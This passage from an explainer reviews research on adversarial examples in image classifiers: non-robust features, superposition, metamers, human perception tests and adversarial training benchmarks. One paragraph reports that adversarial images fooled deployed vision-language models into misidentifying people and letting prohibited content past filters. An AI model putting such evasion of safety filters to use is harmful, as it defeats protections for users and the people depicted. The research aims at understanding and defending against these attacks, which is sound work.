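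They also analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose there are two independent measurements, one with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and the other with class means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but changing the second measurement by 0.125 moves an average member of either class to the boundary. If the classifier ignored the second measurement, the first would have to change by 1 to have the same effect, but accuracy would fall to 84%.

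In this setting, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against an attacker limited by straight-line distance does not change the means but blends the covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on measurements with small variances. This case resembles the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, except that here the direction in which the data hardly vary does separate the classes.

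On this view, a decision boundary passes close to ordinary images because it follows patterns that predict labels but that people do not use. This explains how the boundary's position helps a network classify images, whereas the geometric explanations describe only where the boundary lies.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition covers a robust feature with a useless, fragile one mixed in. They reply that such mixtures could not explain the fixed-target result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would then learn nothing valid about ordinary ones. That seems right, but the theory still lacks a satisfactory definition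 of a non-robust feature.

### A dataset stripped of non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used a robust, adversarially trained network to filter them. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network.

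Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under attack at two limits per pixel value:

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 3/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

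At a perturbation limit of 3/255, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the data clearly contribute to the vulnerability. At 8/255, the usual limit, the benefit disappeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked similar networks with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used by RobustBench. At a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.4% in one set-up and 3.5% in another. They concluded that robust features alone are not enough for robustness.

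Crawford and colleagues instead infer that the network trained with rebuilt images had found non-robust patterns inside the supposedly robust images. Most successful attacks on it at 8/255 still worked by altering predictive patterns. When the team used that network to rebuild images in turn, the results looked much more like those from a standard network than a robust one. If they are right, choosing the training images carefully cannot fully determine what a network learns from them.

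### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Not every adversarial example carries a useful pattern. Nakkiran built some that do not by attacking one network, $f$, while keeping ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, correct. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

Lowering the first term makes $f$ predict the target class, and lowering the second keeps the other networks predicting the true class $y$. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack succeeded against $f$ on 98.6% of images. Only 0.8% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary attacks. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images. A network trained on them gave the correct label for only 2.5% of ordinary test images, and its labels matched the visible rule for 75.9%.

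Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel value. After a single pass through the training data, the same network was still robust.

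Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They wrote that fixing the flaws of individual networks would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features, and that they had not meant to claim all adversarial examples come from such features.

How common each kind is depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford and colleagues ran the original and altered images through four more networks, identical to the attacked one except for their random starting parameters. If the four networks' combined output changed by less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack had probably found a flaw peculiar to the attacked network. Such flaws accounted for 64% of the successful attacks at 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The measure treats a weakness common to all the networks as coming from the data, although networks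 of one design could also share a flaw in that design. The flaws still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found plenty of them, but a standard attack mostly alters predictive patterns once the limit is large enough to allow it.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels were needed for learning. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled photographs of clothing, calling a dress an "8", for example. A network trained on the photographs with those labels read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace attributes these results to distillation, in which a network trained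 on another network's answers, even wrong ones, picks up what that network has learned.

This is a fair warning against reading too much into the random-target result, but it does not explain the fixed-target one. Without the added patterns, the fixed-target dataset would be CIFAR-10 with the class names shifted, and a network trained on it would get almost everything wrong. Nakkiran's images also carry labels that match the first network's answers, yet a second network learned almost nothing useful from them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues add that their own hypothesis predicts that features will pass from one network to another, since the first network could not pass on useful features it did not have.

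### Transfer between models

Non-robust features may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network fool others. Networks trained on the same kind of data tend to find the same predictive patterns, so reversing those patterns misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs, each trained on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The more a design learned from these images, the more often ordinary adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled it. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since they rarely fooled other networks and a network trained on them learned almost nothing.

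Li and colleagues found that this sharing has limits. They took images containing only the non-robust features of ordinary supervised networks and used them to train networks by three methods that need no labels: matching different views of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise (diffusion). They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case across training methods, this ratio was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. By the same measure, the supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues come to 0.82 and 0.85 respectively. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

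Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts rather than real features. The disagreement is partly about the word "feature", since a pattern that predicts labels can make a classifier more accurate even though it may be of little use for filling in a missing patch. Still, the results show that the data alone do not determine which fragile patterns a network learns.

Adversarial images also transfer to commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that images altered to fool public models also fooled six deployed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests where the attack aimed to make a model mistake one person for another or let prohibited content through a filter.

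### Superposition

Since 2025, two groups have looked for the cause in the way a network stores features. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and on a common hypothesis each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more features than that, along directions that overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's output $h$ gives

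$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, increasing each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests this on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so the team could compute the right answer after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps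 between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. With unrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strongly correlated inputs led to nearly the same arrangement.

This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples without non-robust features in the data. It does not test the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, because the artificial data contain no faint predictive patterns for a network to learn. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

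Their results on real images are more mixed. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They checked whether the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.79 under the strongest, which reduced the representation to fewer dimensions. So when a network has enough dimensions to keep its ten classes separate, overlap in the final layer explains little about the attacks. Superposition in earlier layers might explain more, but the features there are unknown and much harder to measure.

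Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not change the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they compared standard and adversarially trained versions. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features, were more accurate on the robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. An attack also increased the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351.

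The comparison does not distinguish between the two theories. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, it has fewer features to store, which would also make the autoencoder's task easier. Both theories may be true. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

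### What the labels leave open

Labels alone do not determine which patterns a network should use. If fragile patterns really predict the labels, a network that uses them is doing what it was trained to do, and a better-behaved training procedure will not stop it. Crawford and colleagues tried one such procedure, sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss. It made flaws specific to one network rarer, but the average straight-line change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

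Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers will require designers to build human priors into training. They describe adversarial training as one such prior, since it discourages the network from relying on any pattern that a small change can reverse. It does this whether or not people use the pattern, and in the replication by Crawford and colleagues it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Training that uses knowledge about shapes, parts or symmetries could in principle be more selective.

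Superposition would make the designer's job harder, because a network that had learned only patterns people approve of could still confuse those patterns if it stored them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis expect that reducing the overlap would also reduce the network's capacity, since superposition lets it represent so many features.

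## Which images a network treats as alike, compared with people

If a network relies on patterns that people do not use, it should label any picture with the right patterns a cat, even if a person sees only static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large this set of pictures is. They concluded that the images a network confidently labels "cat" vastly outnumber those that people would call cats, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is much less certain, partly because of how the team collected its images.

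### Sampling the images a network calls a cat

For each class $c$, the team defines a region that contains every image to which the network gives that class with over 90% confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. The team calls this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

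Such a region contains too many images to list, so the team sampled it. Their program starts with an image whose pixel values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. It then changes the image step by step, much as projected gradient descent does, except that it raises the probability of the class and can change pixels by any amount within their legal range. It stops as soon as the probability passes 90%. The team collected up to a million images per region this way.

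They then measured how many directions the images spread out in. Any cloud of points has a set of perpendicular axes, each with its own variance $\lambda_j$, and the participation ratio combines these variances into one number:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

With three equal variances of 2, this gives 36/12 = 3, so the cloud counts as fully three-dimensional. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it gives 36/18 = 2, because most of the spread lies along one axis.

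| Network | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

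Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images.

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It has no fixed classes, so the team defined each region as the images that score at least 0.6 against a given caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static.

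### From dimension to distance

A region that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any given image. To make this precise, the team replaced the region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point, and estimated the average squared distance to it from another random point:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

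The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions, where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

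If the radii are large enough, the second term disappears. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is then about 510 when $d$ is 10, 470 when $d$ is 250, and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. A standard attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of about 3. According to the formula, that is enough to reach a 3,060-dimensional region but far too little to reach a 250-dimensional one.

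### The test on 18 networks

If this argument is right, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be harder to attack. The team tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies on RobustBench ranged from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional regions, and the search from static had to travel farther to reach them, with the average squared distance rising from almost zero to about 600. The pattern was similar on ImageNet. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for natural images.

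Most of the samples looked like static to the team, even for networks with fairly high robust accuracy. The exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, with 60%, produced recognisable dogs and horses from regions with ratios of about 300. A third, with 43%, produced nothing recognisable from regions with ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000. These are the team's own impressions, not the results of an experiment with participants.

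The correlation looks solid, but it does not show that a region's dimension causes the vulnerability. Nobody reduced the dimension directly to see whether the network became more robust. The robust networks are robust mostly because of adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy independently.

The fixed threshold of 90% may also exaggerate the trend. According to Salvatore and colleagues, standard networks often give correctly classified test images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks give them only 60–70%. A robust network's region therefore contains only images that it classifies with far more confidence than most real photographs of the class. It would probably be smaller and farther away even if the network divided up the images as a standard network does. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make the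 comparison fairer.

The formula also fits the robust networks poorly. If a region with 250 dimensions were about 470 away in squared distance, reducing it to 10 dimensions would increase that by less than a tenth. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still gets 29% of test images wrong under attacks that move them by at most about 3. Part of the discrepancy arises because an attack succeeds with any wrong answer, even an unconfident one. But the formula also wrongly assumes that the region has no thickness in the remaining directions. A network's confidence changes continuously with the image, so if it is above 90% at one point, it stays above 90% in a small neighbourhood in every direction. Strictly speaking, every such region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, and the participation ratio describes only how evenly a particular set of samples spreads.

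### How much of the dimension comes from the static

This matters because all the samples started as static, which spreads equally in every direction. If the network needs only a tiny change to become 90% confident, the program stops almost immediately and the sample is still essentially static. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the standard networks.

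Other results in the appendices also suggest that the samples inherited their dimension from the starting static. For standard networks, the samples' variances cluster narrowly around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform static (1/12, or about 0.083). Like static, the samples have a flat frequency spectrum, whereas natural images have much more power at low frequencies. The result for the gibberish caption also fits this explanation, since the starting static was the same whatever the text.

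The dimension and the distance are therefore not independent measurements. Static the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a total variance of 256. If the search moves images by a squared distance well below that, the sample keeps nearly the full dimension of static, so only a search that moves images far can produce a low dimension. Distance and dimension would be strongly related even if the dimension of the region explained nothing.

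One appendix partly addresses this by starting the search from photographs of other classes, with "truck" as the target. Across the networks, the distances closely tracked those from static and were slightly shorter. This shows that the distance results apply to photographs, but the team did not measure the dimension of the new samples. For a standard network, the samples presumably moved so little that they kept roughly the low dimension of photographs. In that case, the measured dimension of the same region would be near 10 or near 3,060, depending on whether the search began from photographs or static.

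The distance result still holds. The regions a standard network classifies confidently pass very close to almost any image, whether noise or a photograph, while a robust network's lie much farther away. This agrees with the boundary measurements of Paiton and colleagues.

Earlier work provides better evidence that the regions extend in nearly every direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image of another class and chose a random flat slice through it. They searched the slice for an image that the network placed in the target class with at least 50% confidence, then repeated this with slices of more and fewer dimensions. If a slice needs $d$ dimensions before it reliably meets the region, the region has about 3,072 − $d$ dimensions. For well-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the regions had more than 3,000 dimensions.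 This method does not depend on the spread of the starting points, and the team found that the choice of starting images had no effect.

In that study, however, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. More training data also raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. These results do not contradict the 2026 correlation, because it concerns a different kind of robustness and the networks in the comparison differed mainly in width. But they make it doubtful that a lower dimension is better in general.

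The two papers also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, which would mean that the most robust networks already match it. The 2026 figure of about 10 is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also report that 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, which limits the ratio to about 121 under the formula above.

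Neither figure describes everything a person would call a cat, which also includes drawings, toys and very noisy photographs. Researchers can't sample that set by following a gradient through a person's visual system, so they have instead shown people the images that networks treat as alike.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to neural networks. The researchers recorded a layer's response to a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until the layer responded in almost the same way. All later layers then match as well, including the final answer, because each layer receives only the output of earlier ones. The researchers kept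 a resulting image only if its match to the original was far closer than the match between random pairs of images, and the network gave it the same class as the original.

About 20 people per experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people did worse on metamers from later layers, and were close to chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the originals. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result, with metamers that sounded like noise. So did networks trained without labels, and networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

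These metamers also started as static, but that is less of a problem here, because finding such images is enough to show that a network ignores differences that matter to people, whatever fraction of the network's region they make up. They are cases of excessive invariance, in which a network gives the same answer even though a change to the image has changed the correct label. With an adversarial example, the network makes the opposite error and changes its answer when it should not.

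Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have clearly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, that were about equally robust. The version that smoothed the image before reducing its resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Robustness alone therefore does not explain why adversarial training helps.

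Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too, and the metamers they failed on tended to be hard for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its search switched between several networks every few steps and could produce natural-looking, recognisable images that matched late layers in all of them, while metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable.

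The images found also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that differ as much as possible from the original while a chosen layer's response stays the same. These images were much farther from the originals than metamers were, but for the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised them far more often than they recognised metamers. A network's set of equivalent images thus contains both recognisable and unrecognisable ones, and no single search finds a representative sample.

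### Whether people can guess the network's answer

People who see only static in an image may still pick up some of what the network responds to. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked most of them to guess the machine's label. Five of the eight experiments used meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects, much like the samples from Salvatore and colleagues' regions. The other three used altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional models. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one with 400.

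The headline figures were high. In the first experiment, 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this way of counting rewards very slight agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it, and by the same method 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a participant chose the network's label:

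| Pictures | Options | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 62% |
| Patterns, all labels shown | 48 | 2% | 10% |
| Static | 8 | 12.5% | 29% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11% | 16% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 50% | 60% |

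People and networks do agree, but only modestly, and Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement depended heavily on which other labels people could choose from. A network called one pattern containing a bright orange curve a volcano. When the other options might also be orange and curved, such as a table lamp or a missile, people did little better than chance. Over ten such pictures, agreement was 28.5% with four options, compared with 49.8% when the wrong options were random. Networks classified the same pictures with over 99% confidence when choosing from all 1,000 labels. On static that the team generated itself, agreement was at chance.

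Their last experiment used pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the wrong labels were plausible, people agreed with the networks' labels slightly less often than chance would predict. This is a problem for any simple version of the idea that quirks of single networks explain the mismatch with people, since these networks agreed with one another.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer when the changes were tiny and spread over the whole image. They suggested that this might reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

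### Whether small changes sway people

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial perturbations on people. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each image very briefly and chose between its true class and the class that the attack aimed for. Their error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was turned upside down. But the perturbations were large, changing pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, and may simply have hidden part of the object.

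The later experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and setting no time limit. In the most convincing one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. An attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose which picture looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Since the pair was the same for both questions, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not produce the effect.

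People chose the predicted picture about 6 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all sizes of change. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose it on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the changes chose it on 85.3%. The human effect is very small but statistically reliable, so limited eyesight cannot be the whole explanation. People made few errors when they classified altered images one at a time, even at 16 steps.

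These results slightly weaken the claim that people do not use the patterns that attacks alter. People seem to use some of these patterns, but give them far less weight than networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They designed the image changes to fool several networks at once, which probably favoured patterns that many networks share.

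A further experiment supports the idea that people can see some of these patterns. People preferred changes made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, to changes made with convolutional networks. The preferred changes followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of these edges.

### Recognisable images that divide robust networks

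Static is an unfair test in one respect, because a classifier learns to tell objects such as dogs and lorries apart and has no "none of these" option for meaningless patterns, although it could spread its confidence over many classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reduces this problem by using pictures that people classify consistently.

The team took four robust ImageNet networks and searched for pictures that two of them would confidently place in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. An earlier version of the method, which adjusted pixels directly, often produced unrecognisable pictures when both networks were robust. The search needed no gradients, so masked gradients alone could not make a network seem to match people's judgements.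 It produced 1,008 pictures covering every pair of networks and eight classes. Sixty people judged the pictures, ten per picture, by choosing between the two networks' answers.

The four networks matched individual people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority of the other participants matched them on 85% to 87%. The networks' average had to be 50%, however closely they resembled people, because each picture was chosen for two networks' disagreement about it and people had to pick one of the two answers. A network with boundaries where people draw them would have matched people's choices in most of these disagreements, but no network did much better than the others.

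The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to create the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, which is clearly above chance but well below the 81.3% agreement between participants. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search picked pictures on which robust networks disagree.

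## Adversarial training, and digits it makes a classifier misread

The robust networks in those comparisons get most of their robustness from adversarial training, the method researchers compare nearly every other defence with. Adversarial training assumes that no permitted change to an image alters what the image shows. On handwritten digits, where classifiers withstand the largest changes, this assumption fails often enough that robust classifiers misread altered digits that most people read the same way.

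### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most on an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer problem is to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst losses. If the loss is small even after the worst change, no permitted attack can succeed.

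Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between rough solutions to the two. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled images.
2. It moves each image to a random point in its norm ball.
3. It alters each image by several steps of projected gradient descent against the network's current parameters.
4. It computes how the loss on the altered images, still with their original labels, depends on each parameter.
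5. It adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then discards the altered images and draws a new batch.

The attack has to start afresh each time because the network has changed, and yesterday's alterations may no longer fool it.

The method works only if step 3 finds something close to the worst change. To check that it does, Mądry and colleagues started 100,000 attacks from random points around individual test images. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same for all of them. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any other attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 46% in 2017 and scores 44.04% under the stronger attacks that RobustBench now uses, a far smaller drop than for most defences of that period.

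The formula keeps the label $y$ the same for every $\delta$, which is right only if a person would give every image in the ball the same label. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of permitted changes to capture how alike two images look. They called better measures of this similarity an important direction for future research, but most later work kept the norm ball.

### The best results so far

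The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 was 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained the network that achieved it using 300 million artificial images. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) report a slightly higher figure for a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard.

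| CIFAR-10 classifier | Year | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, no defence | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best leaderboard entry of early 2021 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

One entry, MeanSparse, seemed to do better still. It adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. With this operation, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operation lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. MeanSparse likewise seemed to raise another network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

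MeanSparse also holds the top place for ImageNet. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives its score as 62.12% for changes of up to 4/255, but that is the AutoAttack figure, and an adapted attack might well lower it. The best published result is higher and comes from adversarial training alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, and only the last part at full size with three steps. The network reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet test images. It had trained only against changes limited per pixel value, but it also beat earlier networks trained against such changes by about 14 points when the limit was on straight-line distance.

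Accuracy on adversarial examples varies by a few percentage points depending on the attack. One of the four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* classified 52.2% of ImageNet images correctly under a 100-step projected gradient descent attack and 49.7% under AutoAttack.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same design. Where an exact match was available, the robust networks were on average about 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the comparison may understate what is now possible. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adding a diffusion model's internal representations to adversarial training improved accuracy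 on both ordinary and adversarial images, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Whether scale will close the gap

A robust accuracy of 74% is poor for a task with ten classes that ordinary networks have almost completely solved. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would fix this. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, from generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For a perfect generator, it reduces to

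$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

The formula was useful at realistic scales. It implied that earlier leading networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computing budget, reached 71.59%, while the previous design, with 267 million parameters, reached 70.69%.

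It predicts that robust accuracy eventually levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their own best network needed a little over $10^{21}$, about a billion times less. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and the formula describes one family of networks and one training recipe. Wu and colleagues got slightly closer to 90% with a different design and only 50 million artificial images, although they trained it for a very long time. The safer conclusion is that the current recipe needs a very large amount of computation long before it reaches 90%.

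### People under the same attacks

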